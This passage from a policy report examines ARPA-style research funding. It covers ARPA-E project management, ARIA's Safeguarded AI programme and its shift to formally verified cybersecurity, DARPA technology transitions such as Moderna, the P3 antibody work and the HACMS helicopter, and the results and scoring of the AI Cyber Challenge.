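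A manager who overrides the reviewers seems to lose little in the short run. That doesn't mean the manager chooses better than the reviewers, and a lottery among the plausible proposals might have done equally well. A manager does have an advantage over both reviewers and a lottery, because the manager can consider all the proposals together. A reviewer who reads six proposals cannot tell that the program already has four lithium projects and needs something else.

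### Changing and stopping projects

After selection, the team and the program director agree on a budget, a schedule and technical milestones. ARPA-E awards averaged $2.3 million. Every quarter the team reports to and meets with the director, who rates the project green (on track), yellow (behind, but able to recover) or red (has missed a critical milestone and may not recover). The director may make the next milestone harder if the team met the last one easily. When the team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may then change the target, move the date or drop the milestone. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed.

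In theory, the power to stop projects lets a funder take more risks. Suppose a manager starts ten three-year projects at $1 million a year each, and after a year five are clearly hopeless. Stopping them frees $10 million, enough for three new projects of the same size. A funder that must honor every grant to the end would spend that $10 million on the five hopeless projects.

ARPA-E seldom stopped projects. Its directors raised budgets and extended schedules more often than they cut them, adding $0.2 million and half a year on average. The Academies count 25 early terminations among 440 projects, or about 6%, but elsewhere they count only 234 completed projects, which would put the rate nearer 11%. At the 6% rate, the agency saved about 4% of what it had awarded if each stopped project still had two-thirds of its money left.

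ARPA-E at least tended to stop projects that were struggling. All but three of the stopped projects were rated red at the end, and projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early than others. ARPA-E has no automatic rule for stopping projects. A director might have reason to wait, because about a third of the projects rated red in one quarter had improved by the next. If that rate held, more than half would leave red within two quarters, though usually only for yellow. The Academies add that a fixed rule could end a good project because its lead scientist had been ill.

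*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, looked at these changes more closely. Program staff changed schedules most, and they reacted more to bad performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer early results than projects that ended up at a similar size without a cut. Most likely, staff recognized weak projects and cut them, but the cuts themselves could also have reduced the results.

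There is also a serious argument against managing researchers this closely. Azoulay and two other economists found that biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who were free to change direction, published more high-impact papers than similar scientists with conventional federal grants and fixed aims. Azoulay and colleagues respond that under the ARPA model the manager explores new directions and the teams test them, so a lot depends on the manager. Close management may also drive some researchers away. The share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by half while Tony Tether, who ran the agency from 2001, pushed strict go-or-stop milestones, though his shift toward applied work was probably also a cause.

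Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the parts of the model work only when used together. A funder that lets managers pick divisive projects but never stops the bad ones takes on the risk without limiting its losses. Nobody has tested this properly.

### Where the model fits

The first of Azoulay and colleagues' three conditions for using the model is a clear mission with goals and sub-goals that a manager can measure. They doubt that the model would suit an effort to understand the human brain, because scientists cannot say what percentage of the brain they understand.

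The second condition is a technology that exists but is still young. Technologies usually improve slowly at first, then rapidly, then less and less. The model suits the start of this process, when a concept has had little attention and has plenty of room to improve. It doesn't suit basic science, which comes too early, or polishing a mature product, which comes too late and which companies will generally pay for themselves.

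The third condition is a market that works too badly for good ideas to reach users unaided. Azoulay and colleagues cite energy, where a newcomer needs a lot of capital and must immediately compete with established suppliers, and defense, where secrecy may prevent a company from selling its product elsewhere. Ordinary drug development fits this condition less well, since large companies routinely buy start-ups with promising drugs. Bioterrorism vaccines fit it better because they have no private market.

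Defenses for AI meet these conditions unevenly. Proving that a firewall can't be bypassed is a goal with a clear test, while keeping advanced AI under human control is harder to test and closer to a goal like understanding the brain. AI also develops so fast that a method can be new when a manager writes the program and mature before the teams finish.

Even where the model fits, it is hard to tell whether it is working. Supporters cite the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft, which DARPA helped create, but a fair test would compare these well-known successes with everything else DARPA funded. Waiting for a similar success from a younger agency doesn't settle the question either. Suppose that one well-chosen project in a thousand transforms an industry. ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015, so even if it chose them all well, it had a 62% chance of having no such success. Counting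 patents and papers is quicker, but it favors steady projects, which the agency was not created to fund.

In 2017 the National Academies found clear signs that ARPA-E was making progress toward its goals, but could not say how far it would get. That is a reasonable verdict on a young agency, though it gives Congress little to judge by. Individual program managers are even harder to hold to account, because they have moved to another job by the time anyone knows how their programs turned out.

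### Britain's version

ARIA is the closest British copy of the model. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 created it and allows it to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but has a high risk of failing. Parliament also exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, and the research it commissions from ordinary public procurement rules. These freedoms save time but make it harder for outsiders to check how the money is spent, which matters more when one person decides so much.

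The UK's science department, DSIT, plans to increase ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £220 million the next year and £400 million in 2029/30. That would still be only about 4% of what the country's main research funder receives.

A programme director at ARIA works within an "opportunity space", a broad area that the agency thinks is important and neglected. The director publishes a thesis for a programme, takes criticism on it, and then invites proposals. The thesis must describe something that would change people's idea of what is possible, could bring very large benefits and is unlikely to happen without ARIA. The last requirement, a test of additionality, later caused trouble for the programme described below. ARIA recruits directors in groups, and the third group starts in May 2027.

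The opportunity space Trust Everything, Everywhere now has two AI programmes. Scaling Trust, on how AI agents can deal with one another securely, is taking applications, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The other, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million.

ARIA is independent of ministers but has still faced political pressure from the House of Lords. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, then defended its partnerships with American investors and said that keeping science companies in Britain was "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

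### Safeguarded AI changes course

When Safeguarded AI began in 2024 under programme director David Dalrymple, it aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work where mistakes are dangerous, such as in power grids, with a mathematical guarantee of safety. An AI system would propose actions, and a "gatekeeper" would let through only those with proof that they met agreed safety limits. Dalrymple hoped a convincing demonstration would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

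The work had three parts. Some teams would build the mathematical tools, starting with a £3.5 million call for proposals. One nonprofit would receive £18 million to train AI models to use the tools. Other teams would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials and similar problems.

The £18 million competition had two rounds. In the first, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Dalrymple recounts in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that, shortly before the second round closed, he told colleagues he was more likely than not to choose nobody. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, were consistent with this. He now thought commercial models would soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to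 buy. ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, the then chief executive approved, and ARIA cancelled the competition.

The £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, went to the mathematical tools. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems such as energy grids, but let the first-round projects run to their scheduled end. For one of these, the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that fast progress had disproved one of the programme's premises, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A demonstration of a safer way to release a powerful model has much less influence if anyone can already use the model through a chat window.

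Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director. A revised thesis followed in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would aim to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

The new plan relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what its specification requires. A proof covers every case the specification describes, while testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Engineers write the specification, AI agents write the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI agents, because a faulty proof will not pass. But people still have to get the specification right and check the assumptions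 behind it, such as how the hardware behaves. Ammann expects this to become the main job for humans, and part of the programme is about tools for doing it.

DARPA's HACMS program, which Fisher led before she joined ARIA, produced good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Its verified components held up under sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. But the effort of writing proofs rose steeply with the size of the software. The ARIA programme is a bet that AI will remove most of this effort. Dalrymple's first candidate was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires.

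### A sign of health or an expired goal

One reading of the pivot is that ARIA's model, including its additionality test, worked. A manager saw that a third of his budget was about to go to something that would soon exist anyway, and ARIA stopped the purchase after a couple of conversations, before the money was spent. A conventional funder would probably have completed the competition, because the call was public and the applicants had done nothing wrong. The winner would then have spent years catching up with commercial models.

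This was a fairly easy test of the model, however, because cancelling a competition before anyone has won is much less painful than ending contracts with teams that have hired staff, which ARIA chose not to do. Up to five teams had spent three and a half months on proposals that ARIA never judged. Azoulay and colleagues warn that an agency of this kind depends on researchers' willingness to share their ideas with it, and a few more cancellations like this could make good teams hesitate. The account of the decision also comes from ARIA.

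The less flattering reading is that research goals in AI become obsolete before a program ends. The original thesis appeared in early 2024. Its plan for machine learning was obsolete by November 2025, and its political aim had gone by the following spring. The program runs until the end of 2027, so its first goals lasted less than half that time. ARPA-E's $100 target held up much better, because a cheap battery is useful no matter who builds it. The £18 million plan depended on predicting what the largest AI companies would not do, and those companies were spending far more than ARIA.

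ARIA was right to cancel the plan. By then, AI that can do advanced mathematics was no longer a neglected technology, so the plan was a poor fit for ARIA's funding model. A manager designing an AI defense should ask which parts of it AI companies are likely to build for their own reasons, and spend the money on the rest. AI companies probably won't build verified software for water systems, for example, since they don't need it to sell their models.

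The mathematical tools are a harder case, and the £18 million now depends on them. AI companies also want better reasoning and could build their own proof tools. Dalrymple responds that ARIA will release its tools openly so that companies can train their models on them, and that better models will in turn make the tools more valuable. This is plausible, but ARIA has not reported that any AI company has adopted the tools, which would be the evidence for it.

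The programme's current design reflects some lessons from that experience. Ammann says she will keep adjusting what counts as an ambitious goal as AI improves, and may open another call in 2027. As of December 2026, ARIA accepts cybersecurity proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter, and it may fund none of them. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team of attackers tries to break each verified system. An eight-week goal has much less time to go out of date. But the programme has time for only about six more full sprints before it ends, and whoever takes over the verified software will need to maintain it for far longer than that.

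## How research programs hand their results to users

Even an excellent program's results won't reach users unless somebody outside the research agency agrees to take them over and pay for the next stage. At DARPA, this is usually the Army, the Navy or the Air Force. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), commissioned by DARPA, traced how some 50 products left the agency in the 1990s. About 60% went straight to a military service's purchasing office, which paid to build them into its equipment. About 30% went to a company that paid for further development itself before selling to a service. The other 10% went to a military laboratory for more research. The study gave the products that went through companies the highest average rating for impact.

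### Two years to get into the budget

Before a military service can buy a prototype, its officials have to propose the purchase in a budget plan, senior Pentagon officials have to review the plan, and Congress has to approve the money. This can take almost two years, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), while DARPA programs typically last three to five years.

If a four-year program has a working prototype at the end of its third year and a service immediately proposes to buy it, the money arrives near the end of year five, about a year after DARPA's funding stops. To avoid the gap, the service would have to propose the purchase at the end of year two, before the prototype works, or at the end of year one in a three-year program. A large company can keep its team together through a year without funding, but a start-up or a university group probably can't.

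The manager who could have argued for buying a program's product has often left by the time the purchase is considered. The Potomac researchers found that DARPA had few effective ways to keep promoting a product after its program ended, particularly without the original manager. The National Academies saw no harm from changes of director at ARPA-E, but they assessed the projects themselves, not efforts to find buyers.

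The people who want a technology may not control the money. Pentagon research officials told GAO of several cases in which the commands that run military operations had asked for a technology that was ready, but no service had budgeted for it. The research officials had no power to make a service pay.

Since 2022, the Pentagon's Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies program has paid smaller defense suppliers to start producing finished products before money from the regular budget arrives. One such product is a mine-detecting sensor for uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. The program addresses the delay, but a product will still lose funding later if no military service plans to keep buying it.

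### What the reviews found

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often DARPA's programs lead to something in use. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) looked at the 150 programs DARPA successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO declined to give the share that had transitioned, because DARPA had defined and assessed transitions inconsistently.

GAO examined a random sample of 10 DARPA programs to see what had helped technology move from research to users. The most important factors were military or commercial demand for the planned technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible when a program started. Ten programs are too few to show how much each factor matters, but the finding suggests that managers can judge a program's chances of transition early.

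GAO found that DARPA left its program managers responsible for getting results to users, gave them limited training in this transition work, and did not regularly check their transition plans during program reviews. DARPA also mostly stayed out of the Pentagon's transition programs, whose requirements it found hard to meet within three to five years. GAO recommended regular checks of transition plans, more training and wider release of technical data. The Pentagon replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout each program, and carried out none of the three recommendations.

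The closest thing to a transition rate comes from the older Potomac study, which followed all 18 programs that DARPA started in fiscal 1991. Twelve of them (67%) had led to a product in a military system or in a major system under development. The study compared this with a study of commercial products, which suggested that 18 to 25% of projects at a similar stage would succeed. The comparison probably favors DARPA, since getting a product into a system still under development is easier than launching one successfully. The rate was 78% for the nine programs that either aimed to insert a technology into existing equipment or shared costs with a group of companies, and 56% for the other nine.

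Nearly 90% of the products that transitioned had reached at least readiness level 6, meaning a prototype had worked in realistic conditions. Even so, many of DARPA's customers complained that it tended to stop development too early.

The Pentagon used to recognize a transition mainly when a technology joined a formal purchasing program. An August 2022 memo added other routes, such as a hand-over to industry or another government agency. In February 2024 the Pentagon set up a group to track transitions, and its work was still under way in August 2025, according to GAO. The broader definition is fairer to DARPA, because some of its best-known results reached the public without passing through a weapons program.

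Other Pentagon programs, which fund prototypes for one to three years, report that 42 of 50 projects transitioned in fiscal 2023 and 11 of 14 in fiscal 2024. In the largest of these programs, the military services typically pay at least half the cost, which gives them good reason to find room for the results in their budgets. They have also probably avoided the riskiest ideas, so these rates are a poor standard for judging DARPA.

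### Moderna's early grant

In 2011, DARPA's ADEPT program began investing in vaccines made of genetic material. A conventional vaccine contains a weakened germ or a piece of one. The new kind would carry genetic instructions for the patient's own cells to make the piece that trains the immune system, as DARPA's *Adept/P3* explains.

Moderna, a young company working on RNA, received a $0.7 million "seedling" grant in March 2013. That October, DARPA awarded it up to $24.6 million for as long as five years, according to GEN's *Moderna Therapeutics Scores Up to $25M DARPA Grant*. Moderna (2013) announced that the aim was to develop a fast way to make drugs that cause the body to produce its own antibodies against both natural infections and engineered germs.

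Other funders backed Moderna long before its DARPA award could run out. In January 2015, 15 months after the award, Moderna announced $450 million from private investors. The drug company Merck then agreed to pay $50 million up front for rights to five products and buy $50 million of shares. In September 2016, BARDA awarded Moderna $8 million, with the possibility of up to $125 million, for a Zika vaccine, according to Moderna (2016). Moderna had used some of the DARPA money in its Zika work. US regulators authorized Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, seven years after the main DARPA award, and the government bought it in bulk through Operation Warp Speed.

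Funding therefore continued without a gap, although no military buyer had promised anything. RNA could also lead to ordinary medicines, so investors did not need the Pentagon as a customer. This makes DARPA's effect harder to judge. Merck and the other investors put in $550 million, more than 20 times the DARPA award, and might have backed Moderna anyway. DARPA's most likely contribution was to interest the company in epidemics early, which private investors had little reason to do.

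### An antibody in 60 days

DARPA started the Pandemic Prevention Platform (P3) in 2017 with the goal of having a treatment ready for field use within 60 days of isolating an unknown virus. AbCellera, a company in Vancouver, received a contract for up to $30 million over four years, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Its method was to search a recovering patient's blood for the antibodies that best block the virus, so that a manufacturer could copy the best one as a drug.

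COVID-19 tested the method halfway through the contract. The dates below come from DARPA (2020), HJF's *60 Days to Stop a Pandemic*, and BCBusiness' *The Innovators*. HJF is a foundation that supports military medical research.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| End of February | AbCellera obtains blood from a recovering US patient and goes on to identify more than 1,000 candidate antibodies |
| May | It begins work with the drug company Eli Lilly on large-scale manufacturing |
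| Early June | The first human trial of the chosen antibody, bamlanivimab, begins |
| September | Lilly reports a trial of about 450 patients, in which 1.7% of those on the drug needed hospital care, against 6% on placebo |
| November 9 | US regulators have authorized the drug for emergency use |

The first trial began about 90 days after the blood sample was taken, and authorization came at about 250 days. P3 missed its 60-day goal by a wide margin, but it did well on the part it was designed to speed up, since finding suitable antibodies traditionally takes several years, according to DARPA. Human trials and regulatory review took five of the eight months, and better laboratory methods would have done little to shorten them.

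Funding from Lilly and the US government followed DARPA's, again without a gap. Lilly took on manufacturing while the P3 contract still had about two years to run, and the government agreed to buy almost $700 million worth of the drug. The pandemic had created a buyer, much as the 2014 epidemic did for the Ebola vaccine. But in 2020, unlike in 2014, DARPA already had a trained team under contract and could give it a new task without a new competition.

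Bamlanivimab, alone or in combination with other antibodies, treated at least 700,000 patients. But in April 2021 regulators withdrew the authorization for using it alone because new variants had become resistant. The ability to find the next antibody quickly was therefore at least as valuable as the drug, and it also needed funding after P3. AbCellera could earn money from this ability by working for drug companies, and it signed an agreement with Moderna in 2021.

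### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

DARPA's HACMS program built software with mathematical proofs of its security. Its technical results were excellent, but it was the least successful of the three cases at finding users. In 2013 professional hackers working for the program broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a crew, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was safe from attack, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

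The researchers had first tried their approach on a small quadcopter. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the software on its main computer into sealed compartments so that a break-in at one point could not spread. They then did the same kind of work on the helicopter. The hackers attacked the new version for six weeks and failed. DARPA next gave them control of the compartment that ran the camera, but they could not get out of it. They failed again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board.

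The program also planned for its hand-over. The team used the quadcopter for research and chose Boeing's helicopter for passing the technology to industry, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. A separate team working on ground vehicles built tools that non-experts could use. Boeing's engineers did most of the work of rebuilding the helicopter's software, so a major military contractor learned how to do it.

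DARPA later used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and Fisher (2025) lists eight later DARPA programs on related methods, so much of the money after HACMS came from DARPA itself. According to Aviation Week, Stefanie Tompkins, then the agency's director, told an aviation maintenance conference that many separate defense offices had adopted the approach, but that DARPA had not worked out how to "blanket the community". She compared adoption to immunization, which works best when nearly everybody has it.

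*Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by the Pentagon official in charge of advanced computing and software, reports more than 20 transitions of such methods into purchasing programs over the years. More than 80 programs now use the Pentagon's newer rules for buying software. Even if all 20 transitions were into those programs, about three-quarters of the programs would lack the methods. Collins Aerospace (2025), a large supplier, was still testing the verified core from HACMS with its drone mission software in simulation, with DARPA's support.

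Shull gives four reasons for the slow spread: few people have the skills, the tools are hard to fit into normal software development, many managers believe the cost is prohibitive, and no clear policy rewards adoption. The last two probably matter most. Moderna and AbCellera had products that a government could buy by the dose, whereas HACMS produced a way of working that every contractor would have to learn and every purchasing office would have to request.

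The Senate Armed Services Committee has told the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving these methods into everyday use. DARPA and the services are now jointly paying for trials on working equipment, including the MQ-9 Reaper drone. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months each that will measure the cost, time and expertise involved. The projects run from 2025 to 2028, starting about 12 years after the first attack on the helicopter.

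Shull's office also proposes five levels of proof that a contract could require. The lowest is an automatically produced description of how the software fits together. The middle one is a certificate that the program cannot corrupt or leak data through memory errors, and the highest is a full proof of security against defined attacks. These levels would give purchasing offices something specific to ask for, which they have lacked.

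### ARIA's substitute for a customer

DARPA belongs to the same department as its main customers, the military services. Its managers cannot make a service buy anything, but they know who the buyers are and can share the cost of a trial with them. ARIA has no customer of this kind. It funds work on power grids, biology and AI security, and its parent department does not buy equipment for any of these on the scale that a military does.

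ARIA instead pays outside organizations, called Activation Partners, to help researchers get their work into use. It now has 14, according to ARIA's *Activation Partners*. One of the first, Convergent Research, looks for problems that could be solved by a focused research organization, a team set up to remove a single bottleneck. Newlab, one of five partners added in 2026, will connect researchers with manufacturers, test sites and investors. The BioInnovation Institute will offer business training and access to investors.

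ARIA's *Activation Partners Request for Proposals* (2026) set aside £100 million over three years for up to ten new partners. That is about £33 million a year, or 15% of the budget planned for ARIA in 2026/27. ARIA reviews each partner every quarter, and either side can stop at agreed points. It also wants the partners' activities to continue after its money ends, for example by attracting other funders.

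Only part of this money pays for transition. The other three new partners mainly provide automated laboratories and AI tools, which help researchers get results faster but not find users for them.

The partners are go-betweens, and none has promised to buy what ARIA's researchers produce. This may work well for technology with a private market. The Potomac study gave high ratings to products that went through companies, which supports ARIA's approach, but in each of those cases a company had invested its own money and presumably expected to sell something. An introduction to investors is less useful for a verified firewall that protects water systems if water companies have neither the budget nor an obligation to buy it. ARIA would then need a utility or a regulator to commit, and it doesn't control either.

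### Whether early buyers make research timid

Some people object that seeking a buyer early could push managers toward safe projects. Military customers are often very averse to risk, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, and a manager who needs their approval may offer them a slightly better version of what they already have. The study's data seem to support this objection, since the 1991 programs transitioned unusually often but their products had a lower average impact rating than those of the 1990s as a whole.

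But this evidence is weak. The researchers searched much harder for transitions from 1991 than from other years, and half of the products they found were missing from their earlier list for the decade. Products that a first search misses are more likely to be minor, so the extra searching could have lowered the average by itself.

The opposing argument is that a named user gives researchers a clearer goal. HACMS supports this. A real helicopter and a team of hired hackers gave its researchers a clear pass-or-fail test, and putting two pilots on board was bold. P3's 60-day goal was also based on what people would need in an outbreak, and it was ambitious enough that the program missed it.

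However, naming a user is not enough, because HACMS had one in mind and still waited years for widespread adoption. Requiring a signed buyer at the start would be too strict, because Moderna could not have produced one in 2013. The three cases best support a middle course, in which a manager says at the start who would use the technology, who would have to budget for it and what evidence that buyer would want. The buyer should commit money once a prototype has passed a realistic test, and bridge funding should cover the wait. For HACMS, the missing evidence was what the method would cost on ordinary military equipment. If DARPA and the services had started their 24-month trials soon after the crewed helicopter flight, purchasing offices would have had cost figures years ago.

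## Prize competitions, with DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge as the case

The hackers' attack on DARPA's helicopter was a clear test of the research, but DARPA had already chosen the researchers and paid them whether or not they passed. In a prize competition, which is a form of pull funding, the sponsor publishes the test first, lets teams enter with whatever method they like, and pays according to the results, so entrants carry most of the risk.

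A sponsor can pay the top-ranked entrants or pay anyone who meets a published standard. With ranked prizes, the sponsor knows the cost in advance but must pay the winners however good or bad they are. With a standard, it pays nothing if everyone falls short. Ranked prizes are safer when nobody knows what is achievable, because a standard set too high attracts no entrants and one set too low makes the sponsor pay for something easy.

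Prizes work best when the sponsor can measure success cheaply and many teams can afford to enter. Software meets both conditions. A judge can check a claimed flaw by running the program on the input that is supposed to break it, and an entrant needs little more than skilled people and computers. By contrast, judging a prize for an Ebola vaccine would have required human trials.

### Paying the finalists before the final

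DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, and ARPA-H, its counterpart for health, joined partway through. Teams had to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. The final came a year later, with prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

If the 42 teams had been equally good, each could have expected to win about $200,000 in the final for two years of work. Few small teams would enter on those terms. DARPA therefore gave each of the seven finalists $2 million after the semifinal. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company and one of the finalists, says this money was for improving the systems over the next year. Shellphish, a finalist with members at Arizona State University, had also received $1 million in March 2024 for its early work, according to ASU. It finished fifth and won nothing in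 the final, but it had already received $3 million.

DARPA (2025) put the total prize money at more than $29 million, so less than a third of it depended on the final. Although the AI Cyber Challenge was formally a prize, for the finalists it worked much like push funding with a bonus at the end. The 35 teams eliminated in the semifinal carried far more of the risk.

Computing was the other cost that could have kept small teams out. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by organizers and finalists, reports that each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial AI models in the scored round. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in credits. Five of the seven teams used less than a quarter of their model credits, and only the winner nearly used up its cloud budget.

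### Real software with planted flaws

DARPA had run a similar competition before, the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), in which teams built systems that attacked and defended programs written for the contest. The programs were binaries, the machine-readable form in which most software ships, and ran on a special operating system. The test was easy to control, but a winning system still had to be adapted to the software people actually use.

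The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source projects instead, such as the Wireshark network tool and the curl library for transferring data. This made the results more relevant, but nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so judges couldn't tell how many a system had missed. The organizers therefore planted their own flaws, mostly written by hand and modeled on past ones, in copies of the projects so they could measure what share each system found.

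The finalists worked from source code, the human-readable text of a program. That suited open-source projects, but many medical devices and industrial controllers run software that outsiders can see only as compiled binaries. Trail of Bits later had to build an entirely new system to examine medical devices, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

### A score that rewarded repairs

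The organizers based the points on how much of a developer's time each submission would save, or waste if it was wrong. A proof of a flaw, meaning an input that makes the program misbehave, earned one or two points, depending on speed. A patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program earned three to six. A system could also earn up to one point for judging whether another tool's bug report was genuine. If it linked its proof, patch and report for the same flaw, it gained up to seven points if the links were right and lost up to seven if any was wrong.

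Wrong submissions also reduced a system's whole score on a task. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, but one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, was ahead of Trail of Bits before these penalties but finished 8.7 points behind, which cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money.

The accuracy rule reflects a real problem. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. A contest that paid only for finding flaws would have encouraged more such submissions.

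Patches, however, take much more work to judge than proofs. A patch can stop the crash and pass the project's own tests while leaving the underlying mistake in place or changing what the program does. The organizers therefore checked submitted patches by hand, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). Zhang and colleagues tested two standalone AI patching agents on the same flaws and found that 38% and 46% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. The organizers could check a few hundred patches by hand, but a prize that paid for thousands would need a less laborious method.

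The organizers also tested the competition itself. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw before its patch could count, which penalized teams good at fixing flaws but weak at finding them. For the final, they instead judged each patch against the proofs from all the teams. They also held three unscored practice rounds with separate challenges, so they and the teams could fix problems before money was at stake.

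### The 2025 results

The scored round lasted about 143 hours. The table compares it with the semifinal, using figures from program manager Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, and from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
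| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

DARPA lowered its count of planted flaws after the prize ceremony. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the percentages rose. DARPA said only that the competition's administrator had reviewed the count. The organizers did not score five of the 53 challenges, which lacked the small test programs that feed inputs into the software, and this may explain the difference. News reports from the day of the ceremony, such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, still carry the lower percentages.

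Teams improved between the two rounds mostly by finding more flaws. The share of planted flaws they found more than doubled, while the share of found flaws they patched rose from 68% in the semifinal to 80% in the final. Better AI models and a year of funded work presumably explain much of this, but the final was also set up differently. Teams had larger budgets and could run their own computing. Nearly half of the planted flaws were inside a recent code change of at most about 1,400 lines, which greatly narrowed the search.

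Some of the 54 flaws were also not hard to find. Programmers have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Zhang and colleagues found that the finalists' systems solved 22 flaws that fuzzing alone could not, so fuzzing could have found the other 32. They credit AI models with most of those 22.

The ranking mainly measured reliability. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, scored 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219, largely because its system kept running. The systems of Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably after one very large project filled their disks. 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-best score for finding flaws but finished sixth after an error in its submission code lost it most of its patch points. Rewarding reliability was reasonable, since it matters to anyone who wants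 to use these tools, but 42-b3yond-6ug may have had better methods than some of the teams ranked above it.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of them in August 2025, with 11 patches. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics later reproduced 27 candidate issues before anyone reported them to the projects. Some turned out not to be security problems. The developers of Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect errors when it processes documents, so a crash of that kind doesn't count as a security flaw.

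### What $152 paid for

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards companies pay for bug reports, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The slides define a success as a proof, a patch, a judgment on a bug report or a set of links. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the round, so $152 implies about 2,400 successes, far more than the number of flaws. The count probably includes repeated proofs and several teams' work on the same flaw. One system sent in more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw after a breakdown.

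Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates the cost of using one system, because seven teams duplicated one another's work, and it leaves out the salaries of the people who built the systems. But it is probably closer than $152 to what each repaired flaw cost in the competition.

### Getting the systems into use

Kathleen Fisher, then at DARPA, explained in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that finalists had to release their systems as open-source software to collect their prize money. Four teams did so on the day of the prize ceremony, and the others followed within weeks. This is a strong condition for a prize because it lets anyone use the systems.

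By March 2026, however, Chin and colleagues judged all seven systems largely unusable outside the teams that built them. The teams had designed them for the competition's cloud setup, which the organizers had since shut down. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 cloud machines. Each team had also built its own versions of the same supporting software, so no one could combine the best parts of different systems. Chin and colleagues include members of Team Atlanta and were presenting their own remedy, so they had some reason to stress the problem. Trail of Bits had released a version that runs on a laptop, and three other teams offered some way to run their systems locally. But the winners agree on the main point, and Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* adds that nobody was maintaining the released code for the long term.

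The remedy, OSS-CRS, is a common framework for running different teams' systems on ordinary machines, separately or together, with a spending limit on AI models. It works with projects set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service, which covers more than 1,000 projects. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, adopted OSS-CRS as a project (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, the system built by the fourth-placed team.

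DARPA and ARPA-H had meanwhile added $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. They paid for results in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 per team. When the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the SQLite database, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA had paid $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, and the other $570,000 went unclaimed.

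Teams have continued since then. The table gives the later totals in Woeste's account, which may overlap with the 83.

| Team | Flaws found | Projects | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 26 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 9, with 8 more in progress |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Linux kernel and other projects | Not given |

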